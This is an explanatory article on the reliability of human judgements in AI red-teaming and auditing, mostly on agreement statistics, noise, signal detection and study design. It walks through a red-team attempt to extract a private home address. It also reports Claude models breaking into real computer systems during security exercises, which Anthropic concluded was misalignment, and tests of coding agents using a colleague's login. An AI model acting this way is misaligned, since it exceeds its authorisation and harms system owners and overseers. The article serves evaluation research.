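# How reliably human red-teamers and auditors judge AI outputs, and how mindset and context affect their judgements

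## What human red-teamers and auditors are asked to judge

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union in its exercises, and computer security adopted it later. In artificial intelligence, red-teamers usually send requests to a chatbot, or set tasks for an AI system that can act on a computer, to see whether the system will produce something harmful or forbidden. An auditor examines a system's behaviour, transcripts or documents and reports whether it is safe or meets a standard. Both jobs end with someone reading what the system did and deciding whether it was harmful, deceptive or acceptable. An evaluator is anyone who makes that decision, from an outside expert to a crowdworker paid by the task.

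Red-teaming has no agreed definition. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, who should do it, what access they need or what they should report. The red-teamers included hand-picked experts with months to work, crowdworkers who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and language models attacking other language models. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The survey also cites a warning from computer security in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may make people share less about a system's weaknesses. The distinction has blurred in AI, where some software that researchers call an "auditor" is used to steer a model towards bad behaviour.

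### One answer, from the attack to the published figure

Suppose a red-teamer asks a chatbot for the home address of a named private person. The chatbot warns about privacy, describes in general terms the public records that contain addresses, and then gives a street and house number. The reply combines something close to a refusal, advice that anyone could find, and what the red-teamer asked for.

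In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 US crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types, without knowing which model they were talking to. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies. At the end they rated, from 0 to 4, how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it a complex and subjective concept.

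So the first verdict on the address comes from the person who worked to get it. Suppose that person gives it a 3.

Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers who had no part in the attacks rate each of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts on the same scale. For the address answer, one reviewer might be impressed by the privacy warning and give a 1, another might give a 2 and the third a 3. The researchers counted 3 and 4 as success, so the attacker's rating would make this attack a success, while two of the three reviewers would have rated it a failure. In the actual study, the four raters often disagreed. Leaving out the attacker's own rating improved agreement slightly, raising kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.49 to 0.55 when ratings were reduced to success or failure.

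Adjudication then settles the cases where judgements differ. It can be a majority vote, a discussion, or a ruling by an expert who applies a written policy. Some exercises skip it. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a two-page summary of the 2022 work, maps the attacks by how successful the attackers rated them.

The final result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that evaluators judge to have produced harmful output. In a test of 200 attempts, 60 might be plain successes and another 20 might divide attackers and reviewers, as the address did. The organisers would then publish a rate of 40 per cent if they sided with the attackers and 30 per cent if they sided with the reviewers, even though the chatbot is the same. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online-safety regulator, places this calculation third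 in a sequence of planning, attacking, analysing and acting. The ten-point difference matters in the last stage, when a firm may retrain a model, add filters or delay a release based on the result.

### Different tasks under one name

Eliciting an output is a separate skill from judging it. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that red-teamers can be contracted experts, employees, volunteers, crowdworkers or ordinary users, but all share a "pseudo-adversarial role" in which they try to cause the harm they hope to prevent. Persistence matters a lot. When the social media company Snap paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI features, its safety team was surprised at how many got past the filters while knowing little about AI. People paid this way have an interest in calling a borderline answer a success, which is one reason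 to have someone else label the outputs.

Evaluators who label harm decide whether or not an output is harmful. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise on cultural bias with experts from nine Asian countries and made annotation a separate stage. IMDA stressed the need for a written guide to borderline cases and for training annotators to use it. Evaluators who grade outputs must also say how bad an output is or in what way it failed. Ofcom describes a five-point scale from the safety firm ActiveFence that separates a proper refusal from a reply in which the model did not recognise a dangerous request, and from a nonsensical one. A safe/unsafe label would not distinguish between the three. ActiveFence separates them because a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request today may answer it once it becomes more capable.

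Reading an agent's transcript is harder still. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running programs, and the evaluator has to find the step that went wrong and know what the user had authorised. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether coding agents would, for instance, use a colleague's login when their own failed. Such a transcript may contain nothing that looks offensive, and the evaluator has to judge whether the agent did more than it was authorised to do. Lim and Neo had their software judge separately mark the verdicts that were "tough calls".

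To decide whether a system is misaligned, meaning disposed to act in ways its developers did not intend, auditors have to judge why it acted as well as what it did. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. In July, when Anthropic had found only three of the incidents, it judged them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later re-ran the models from points inside the transcripts with the evidence altered, and studied their internal activity. It then changed its verdict on the same actions to misalignment, concluding that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also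 rated how worrying each transcript was, but it calls those ratings subjective and has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

### What people still do when software attacks and judges

In much published red-teaming research, no human reads most of the outputs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used trained classifiers to judge success, 35 used a language model, and only 13 used human annotation, often alongside software. The attacks are often automated too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

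People still write the instructions, though, and so decide which harms the software will look for. Feffer and colleagues argue from their 2026 simulations, in which software agents made 22,500 attacks, that automation therefore does not remove humans from the process. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, said that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles in a new field. Automation can, however, let a bad judgement affect later attacks, because an automated attacker often receives a score after each attempt and uses it to plan the next one. A scoring error can then misdirect the whole search, whereas a human red-teamer typically flags the output after the attack is over.

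People also supply the reference labels that researchers use to check automated evaluators. Wan and colleagues ran eight such evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. All eight rejected 918 responses and all eight accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks. The human label therefore matters most where the evaluators disagree. The first author alone labelled the responses, and the team treats these labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

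The remaining job is to review what the software flags. Lim and Neo had software score their 900 audits, and checked by hand the two software judges that scored the agents' behaviour. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog let software run simulated scenarios, then read the transcripts themselves before presenting any as a case of misalignment. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends this arrangement on the ground that the field has no standard definition of success for software to apply. But a reviewer who sees only flagged cases will miss whatever the software fails to flag. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, more than any human team could have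 read, and Claude reviewed those.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same output agree, and validity is how well a judgement captures the harm it is meant to measure. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid.

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the home address example, suppose all the reviewers give the output a 4 after some discussion because they agree that it leaks a private address. Their reliability would be perfect, but if the address did not exist, they would all be wrong to call it a leak. A similar problem arose in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues manually reviewed the results of a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information. The model appeared to have invented some of the addresses, and the researchers could not easily verify other details, such as social security numbers.

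Evaluators who lack the same knowledge can agree on a wrong judgement. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could tell whether code would work, but might accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Adding more evaluators with the same gap in their knowledge raises confidence without correcting the error.

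The criterion itself can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of defining a bad output as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Any two people would agree on every case, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. One of the paper's real examples is a set of supposedly harmful requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. An evaluator who records that the chatbot answered this question is correct, but the published rate then counts a harmless answer as a safety failure.

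Chouldechova and colleagues also show how an evaluator's errors affect the published rate. Let α be the true share of attempts that produce harm, t the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that the evaluator wrongly flags. The published rate will on average be tα + f(1 − α). Suppose two chatbots each produce harm in half of attempts. If t is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the first, its published rate will average 60 per cent. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second, its rate will average 46 per cent. The rates differ even though the chatbots are equally unsafe and the evaluator judges 80 per cent of each chatbot's outputs correctly.

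### When a changed verdict is a mistake

Evaluators judge the same output differently in different contexts, and sometimes they should. Giving out a person's address does less harm, or none, if the person asking is a court officer with papers to deliver, or if the chatbot is part of a service where people have chosen to list their addresses. Advice on extreme dieting is worse on a platform full of children than in a tool for hospital dietitians. Such facts are evidence of how harmful an output is, but evaluators often lack them. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets and concluded that their thinking about risk tends to leave out the context of use and the particular user.

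Other circumstances do not affect the harm. The address is just as dangerous if the evaluator read it after ten appalling transcripts, slept badly, or saw a famous company's name at the top of the page. Evaluators can ask whether a fact changes how likely or how large the harm is, or what the standard permits. If it changes none of these, a verdict that changes because of it is an error. The usual protection is blinding, which means withholding information that should not affect the judgement. For example, the crowdworkers who rated their own attacks for Ganguli and colleagues did not know which model they had been talking to.

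Whether context should affect a judgement depends on the question. The maker's name is irrelevant to whether one answer is harmful, but it may be quite relevant to whether the system will do the same thing next week, if earlier versions have a record of it. Anthropic changed its mind about the three incidents it had reported in July because of new evidence, and keeping the first verdict would have been the worse mistake. An experiment that shows only that context changed people's judgements therefore hasn't shown that they judged badly. Consistency doesn't show that they judged well either, since an evaluator who gives the same label whoever is asking may still be wrong half the time.

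Two evaluators may disagree because one has made a mistake or because they are answering different questions. A human evaluator might miss a house number at the end of a long reply. Automated evaluators make mistakes too, and one that Wan and colleagues tested flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also distinguish whether the model complied with the request from whether its output could hurt anyone. An invented address complies with a request for an address but, on most readings, could not hurt anyone, so two evaluators could judge it differently without either being wrong. Better training will not resolve this kind of disagreement, and the organisers have to specify which question they want answered.

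Some evaluators know the same facts and answer the same question but still disagree, because they weigh privacy, offence or free speech differently. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues call risks that produce this kind of disagreement "dissentive" and risks that everyone agrees are unacceptable in any setting "consentive". By their count, 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. IMDA accepted such differences and advised that the threshold for "harmful" should follow each country's expectations, so the same output could correctly get two different labels. The distinction between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. Feffer and colleagues class the leaking of private information as consentive, but reviewers who all agree that such leaks are unacceptable could still disagree about the address, depending on whether anyone had checked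 that the street was real.

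## How the reliability of a judgement and the effect of context are measured

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two evaluators give the same label. When harm is rare, raw agreement can be high even if the evaluators seriously disagree about which outputs are harmful. Suppose two evaluators read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 50 as harmful, but only 20 outputs are flagged by both. They disagree on 60 outputs and agree on 940, so raw agreement is 94 per cent. Yet each evaluator flags only 40 per cent of the outputs that the other flags.

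### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa takes away the agreement that two evaluators would reach by luck if each gave out the same number of flags but scattered them at random. If pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here each evaluator flags 5 per cent of outputs. By chance, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the outputs and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

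Now suppose harm is common. Each evaluator flags 500 of the 1,000 outputs, and both flag the same 470. They again disagree about 60 outputs, so raw agreement is still 94 per cent, but chance agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.88. Kappa is higher here because 60 disagreements is a small number relative to 500 flags, whereas it is large relative to the 50 flags when harm is rare. In the rare case, most of the agreement comes from outputs that both evaluators would probably have passed anyway, so it does little to raise kappa.

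This correction can make kappa low even when two people agree on most items. Two people checked the material for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bengali, and each accepted 95 per cent of the items. They agreed on nine items in ten, but kappa was −0.01, slightly worse than chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. Some researchers therefore report Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. It was 0.89 for the same two people.

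AC1 has a worse fault for red-teaming, which is that it can be high even when one evaluator has not read the outputs. If that evaluator passes all 1,000 outputs and a careful colleague flags 50, their raw agreement is 95 per cent and their AC1 is about 0.95, but their kappa is zero. A similar pattern appeared in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, where on some tasks one annotator gave every item the same label and kappa was 0.000. The paper attributes this to the paradox and relies on AC1 and raw agreement. That is reasonable if nearly every item was correct, but it leaves open whether the annotator would have noticed an exception. Publishing the full count of who flagged what is safest, because readers can calculate any of these figures from it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw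 agreement alongside the corrected statistics because one label so often dominates in safety evaluation.

A low kappa also doesn't show why evaluators disagree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, ran two software filters on 7,795 questions that people had considered controversial or value-laden. One filter flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052. The filters agreed on 87 per cent of the questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Even if the second filter had flagged every question that the first did, kappa would have been only about 0.13, because nearly all the disagreement came from one filter flagging far more questions than the other.

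Cohen's kappa works for two evaluators who choose between categories. Larger exercises often have dozens of evaluators who each see only some of the outputs, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) gives it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between pairs of evaluators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, researchers can count 0 versus 4 as a larger disagreement than 3 versus 4. Alpha has the same problem as kappa when harm is rare. For the two evaluators who flagged 50 outputs each, it is also about 0.37.

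For numerical ratings, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses with an intraclass correlation of 0.27, so about 73 per cent of the variation came from the experts and from measurement error. The correlation can also be low because the outputs differ little. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports low reliability, 0.60, for only one of its measures, which concerned safety. The paper attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, which left few differences for the raters to agree about.

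An ordinary correlation ignores severity, an evaluator's general tendency to give higher or lower harm ratings than others do. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored teams' creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, but their scores correlated at between 0.35 and 0.55 because they ranked the teams in roughly the same order. An organiser can tolerate differences in severity when the same people rate two chatbots to find out which is worse. These differences distort an attack success rate more, because it depends on how harmful each evaluator thinks an output must be to count as a successful attack.

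### Where the variation comes from

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the error in human judgement into bias, which pushes everyone's judgements the same way, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the book's equations for cancer doctors:

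mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from differences in severity, as when one evaluator consistently gives higher harm ratings than another. Pattern noise comes from how each evaluator reacts to particular outputs. For example, someone who was once stalked may rate a leaked home address as very harmful but rate swearing leniently. Occasion noise, which the book treats as part of pattern noise, comes from passing circumstances such as tiredness, and makes the same person rate the same output differently on another day.

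Statisticians can estimate these components with a mixed model, so called because it combines fixed quantities, such as the overall average, with others that vary at random from person to person or from output to output. For evaluator j's k-th rating of output i:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + oᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the average rating, oᵢ is how much worse than average the output is, sⱼ is the evaluator's severity, rᵢⱼ is the evaluator's particular reaction to that output, and eᵢⱼₖ is what changes from one occasion to the next. The model estimates a variance for each term except μ. Suppose the variances are 1.0 for outputs, 0.4 for severity, 0.4 for particular reactions and 0.2 for occasions. The total is 2.0, so outputs account for half the variation and the intraclass correlation is 0.5. Level noise is √0.4, or about 0.63 points on the rating scale. Pattern noise, including occasion noise, is √0.6,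 or about 0.77 points.

Researchers can tell an evaluator's lasting reaction to an output (rᵢⱼ) from a passing mood (eᵢⱼₖ) only if the evaluator judges that output more than once, because a single judgement always combines the two. *Machine individuality* (2026) fitted the same equation to language models' ratings of words, which was easy because a model can rate a word many times without its last answer affecting the next. People remember their answers, so researchers have to hide the repeats and space them out. They also have to put some repeats on different days, because an evaluator who is harsher all Tuesday will look consistent if the repeats all fall on Tuesday.

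In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) similarly split the variation in 239,521 ratings that 12,649 biomedical experts gave to published papers. In their simplest model, experts' severity explained 26 per cent of the variation and the papers themselves explained 18 per cent. When the model let each expert give different weight to qualities such as novelty or usefulness for teaching, differences between experts explained 61 per cent and the papers and their journals explained 7 per cent, which means that much of what had looked like random error was pattern noise.

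The 61 per cent may be too high, however. The experts tagged the papers with these qualities themselves, so a tag partly reflects the opinion that the rating also expresses. Ward and colleagues showed that the effect vanished when they shuffled the tags at random, but shuffling would also break that link. Most papers also had only one rating, and the experts chose which papers to recommend, so the set contained few bad ones. The outputs should account for a larger share in red-team transcripts that range from flat refusals to plain leaks. A set of only borderline answers might give results closer to those for the biomedical papers.

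Noise in the labels can also distort a system's score. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. It found level noise among both laboratory annotators and online crowdworkers, even though the questions only needed common sense. Noise in the labels changed the estimated performance of the tested version of ChatGPT by more than 4 per cent.

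### Adding the briefing to the model

To measure the effect of context, researchers add the context to the same equation. Let x be 1 when an evaluator has read a suspicious briefing, for example that the chatbot has a record of leaking private data, and 0 when the briefing was neutral:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + (β + bⱼ)x + oᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

The average effect of the briefing is β, and bⱼ is how far evaluator j departs from it. Studies often report only β, which can hide large differences between evaluators. Suppose the briefing raises harm ratings by 0.3 points on average and the standard deviation of bⱼ is 0.4. If the effects follow a normal curve, about 23 per cent of evaluators give lower ratings after the suspicious briefing, perhaps because they resent being steered. An organiser who knew only the average might subtract 0.3 from everyone's ratings, which would make those evaluators' ratings worse.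 The effect can also vary between outputs, since a briefing is more likely to change a verdict on a borderline answer than on a flat refusal, and a further term for each output can capture this variation.

Leaving the terms for individual evaluators out of a statistical model makes chance differences look like real effects. Suppose ten evaluators receive a suspicious briefing, ten receive a neutral one, and each rates 200 outputs. If differences in evaluators' severity account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, each person's 200 ratings largely repeat the same information about that person's severity. For comparing the briefings, the 4,000 ratings therefore provide only about as much information as 98 independent ones, and two or three harsh evaluators in one group could produce a difference by themselves.

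Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, encountered this problem when they reanalysed four sets of ratings of hateful or offensive text, using separate terms for each annotator and each item. In one set, an earlier study had found that annotators' demographic characteristics affected how offensive they found the text. Maurer and colleagues found no such effects of the characteristics by themselves. They suggest that the term for individual annotators may be the reason, though their method also pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero. A simpler safeguard is to shuffle the data and see how often a difference as large appears by chance. Each person's ratings must stay together, so Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled demographic profiles between people. In an experiment with one briefing per person, researchers would shuffle the briefings in the same way.

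### Discernment and threshold

If evaluators flag more outputs after a briefing that encourages suspicion, they may have become better at spotting harm or may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these possibilities. It assumes that each output gives the evaluator some impression of harm, and that harmful outputs give stronger impressions on average, though the ranges for harmful and harmless outputs overlap. The evaluator flags any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. Discernment, or sensitivity (d′), is the distance between the average impressions from harmful and harmless outputs, measured in standard deviations.

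As before, t is the share of harmful outputs that an evaluator flags and f the share of harmless ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½[z(t) + z(f)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The threshold, c, is zero when the evaluator leans neither way and negative when the evaluator leans towards flagging.

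In an invented example, an evaluator flags 80 per cent of harmful outputs and 20 per cent of harmless ones after a neutral briefing. After a briefing that encourages suspicion, the same evaluator flags 90 per cent of harmful outputs and 34 per cent of harmless ones.

| Briefing | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
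| Suspicious | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The briefing has lowered the evaluator's threshold for flagging an output but has not changed their discernment. Someone who looked only at the harmful outputs would wrongly conclude that it had made the evaluator more perceptive. Overall accuracy would be little help either, because it falls only from 80 to 78 per cent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. In a realistic exercise where 5 per cent of outputs are harmful, however, the share flagged rises from 23 to about 37 per cent, and so does the published attack success rate.

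A lower threshold can be right, because the best threshold depends on how common harm is and on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to flag a harmless one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula that amounts to flagging an output when the evidence is at least L times as likely to come from a harmful output as from a harmless one. L is the odds against harm multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If 5 per cent of outputs are harmful, the odds against harm are 19 to 1, and the neutral threshold in the table is best for someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The suspicious threshold would be best for the same person if harm were about twice as common, at 10 per cent. The evaluator therefore responded well if the briefing truthfully reported that this chatbot leaks twice as often as most. If the briefing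 was false or irrelevant, the extra flags are errors.

Real evaluators differ in both respects. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how well people and AI models tell real photographs from generated ones. The people caught 84.7 per cent of the generated portraits and wrongly flagged 14.3 per cent of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2 per cent but wrongly flagged 68.2 per cent, for a d′ of about 1.3. It caught more generated portraits because it called portraits fake more readily, although it was worse at telling the two kinds apart.

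Signal detection theory also shows how much kappa depends on the mix of harmful and harmless outputs. If two evaluators each flag 80 per cent of harmful and 20 per cent of harmless outputs, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68 per cent of outputs whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.36 if half the outputs are harmful but 0.10 if 5 per cent are, even though their error rates are the same. Comparing kappas from exercises with very different rates of harm is therefore risky.

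An evaluator who passes all 20 known harmless outputs has an f of zero, which makes d′ infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs, so that f becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4 per cent. The formulas also assume that impressions of harmful and harmless outputs are equally spread out. If they aren't, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in discernment. Researchers can check this by collecting ratings on a scale, treating each point as a separate threshold and seeing whether d′ stays the same. Most importantly, they need to know which outputs are really harmful. Where reasonable people disagree about that, d′ measures only how well an evaluator matches whoever chose the answers.

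The mixed model can estimate discernment and threshold together. For yes/no labels, researchers replace the rating with z of the probability of a flag and add a term for whether the output is truly harmful. The briefing's effect on harmless outputs is the shift in threshold (0.43 in the invented example), and any additional effect on harmful outputs is the change in d′ (0.01). Both can vary between evaluators. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) designed its experiment on AI overseers to distinguish a change in d′ from a shift in threshold. An overseer given a long record of the steps behind a recommendation might become complacent and miss errors, which would lower d′, or might doubt sound work, which would lower the threshold. The experiment also examined whether the shift differed between overseers.

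### What a sound experiment needs

To test whether a suspicious briefing changes harm labels, researchers need to give one group a suspicious briefing and another a neutral one, then show both groups identical outputs, down to the formatting. They can't just compare labels from last month's suspicious exercise with labels from this month's neutral one, because the attacks and the chatbot may also have changed. The two briefings should be about the same length, so that any difference in labels isn't due to how much each group read.

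Researchers must assign the briefings at random. If organisers choose who reads which, they may give the suspicious briefing to their most experienced people, and any difference in judgements could then come from experience. The cleanest design gives each evaluator only one briefing, so nobody can guess the study's purpose by comparing the two. But this design cannot show how the effect varies between people, because it doesn't show how the same person judges under the other briefing. To estimate that variation, each evaluator has to work under both briefings in random order, judging different outputs under each, with every output appearing under both briefings across the group. The drawback is that evaluators who start with the suspicious briefing cannot forget it when they move on to the neutral one. Researchers can check for this by separately analysing the work each person did under their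 first briefing, as they would in the single-briefing design.

Hidden repeats show how often evaluators change their verdicts when nothing else has changed. If evaluators reverse 10 per cent of their verdicts under the same briefing and 16 per cent under a different one, most of the reversals under the different briefing would have happened without the change. The direction of the reversals is also informative, because ordinary inconsistency on borderline outputs should change verdicts in both directions, while a suspicious briefing should mostly change "acceptable" to "harmful".

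Without outputs known to be harmless, researchers can't distinguish evaluators who are better at detecting harm from those who flag more outputs regardless of harm. The harmless outputs should resemble the rest of the material. For example, an answer that gives a company's public postal address is more useful than a polite answer about baking bread, because it tests whether evaluators can tell a public address from a private one. People outside the experiment have to decide beforehand which outputs are harmful and check facts such as whether an address is real.

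It also helps to include a briefing that should affect judgements in a known way. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that had to tell AI-written texts from human ones. Some prompts stated that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI, which should change a model's threshold for calling a text AI-written but not its ability to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers repeated the test on three of the models with the human share stated first, in case the models were reacting to word order. Both checks could also be used with human evaluators.

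The number of evaluators matters more than the number of outputs for learning how much a briefing's effect varies between evaluators. With 100 outputs under each briefing, an evaluator who flags about half of them will show a change of around seven percentage points either way by chance alone. The mixed model allows for this, but a simple list of each person's change would make the effect look more varied than it is. Even if each person's change were measured perfectly, the estimated spread of the effect would have a standard error of about 24 per cent with ten evaluators and 9 per cent with sixty. Sixty is a lot for a specialist exercise, which is one reason to be wary of claims that a briefing affects everyone alike.

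Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot, training people on practice items and keeping tasks short to limit fatigue. In their survey of 86 people, they excluded six who failed a control question. Exclusions like these can bias a context experiment. If a briefing makes people careless, removing the careless ones also removes part of the effect, so researchers should report the results with and without the exclusions.

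### Pooling judgements and choosing the number of evaluators

Averaging several evaluators' ratings reduces noise because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of σ and the errors are independent, the noise in the average of K evaluators is σ/√K. To halve the noise, an organiser needs four times as many people. A bias that all of them share stays the same size however many there are. In this invented example on a 0-to-4 harm scale, each evaluator's noise is 1.0 and everyone rates outputs 0.5 points too low, perhaps because the briefing called the chatbot safe:

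| Evaluators | Noise in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The total error is the square root of noise² + bias². Increasing the number of evaluators from 16 to 100 costs six times as much and barely reduces the total error, whereas rewriting the briefing might remove the bias at no cost.

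A majority vote can make a shared error worse. If five independent evaluators are each right about 80 per cent of outputs, their majority is right about 94 per cent. But if each is right about only 40 per cent of outputs of a kind that misleads most people, their majority is right about only 32 per cent. Discussion before voting can turn one person's mistake into a shared one. Wahid and colleagues say this of hospital meetings where doctors discuss a case, and suggest that each doctor write down a recommendation first.

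Averaging ratings from several evaluators raises reliability by a predictable amount. If R is the reliability of one evaluator, the reliability of the average of K evaluators is KR / (1 + (K − 1)R). In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), experienced diabetes clinicians rated advice without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. A single clinician's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, and the average of three clinicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.53, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 11 clinicians.

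Organisers with a fixed budget have to choose between more outputs and more evaluators per output. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice using five sets of human labels, including ratings of toxic comments and of the safety of chatbot conversations. They created two artificial models that labelled the same items as the people did, made one slightly worse, and looked for the fewest ratings that would reveal the difference. The usual practice is to collect one to five ratings per item. When they scored the models on how well they matched the whole spread of human opinion, revealing the difference often took more than ten ratings per item, but a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough. When they scored the models on matching the majority label, one or two ratings per item worked best for four of the five sets, and the budget was better spent on more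 items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work by saying that three to five raters are not enough, which is true only if models are scored on the spread of opinion.

For the toxic comments, the most efficient design divided the 1,000 ratings into 120 per comment, which covers only about eight comments. That may be enough to separate two simulated models whose errors follow a single pattern, but it can't cover the many kinds of harm in a red-team exercise. The simulation is also closer to choosing between two automated evaluators than to comparing how often two chatbots misbehave. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the total number of ratings needed varied widely with the material. On one measure of error, it ranged from 200 for one set of labels to 10,000 for another.

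These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice a few people rate many outputs, and each person's severity affects all of their ratings. Suppose an organiser can afford 5,000 ratings to estimate a chatbot's average harm score, and the variances are the ones invented earlier. If five evaluators each rate 1,000 outputs, the standard error is about 0.28 points, almost all of it because those five people may not be typical. If 50 evaluators each rate 100 outputs, the standard error is about 0.13. When the same evaluators compare two chatbots, much of their severity cancels out, and the design with five evaluators and 1,000 outputs may well be better.

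Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by tracking who gave each rating. For toxic comments, where the same small group of people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, when the difference between the models was smaller, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to tell them apart by majority label. Few other datasets would allow the same check, because public benchmarks often leave out identifiers showing which ratings came from the same person.

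## How far evaluators agree, and which evaluators differ

Published figures for agreement between evaluators of AI outputs range from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. Much of this variation arises because some tasks leave more to the evaluator's judgement than others.

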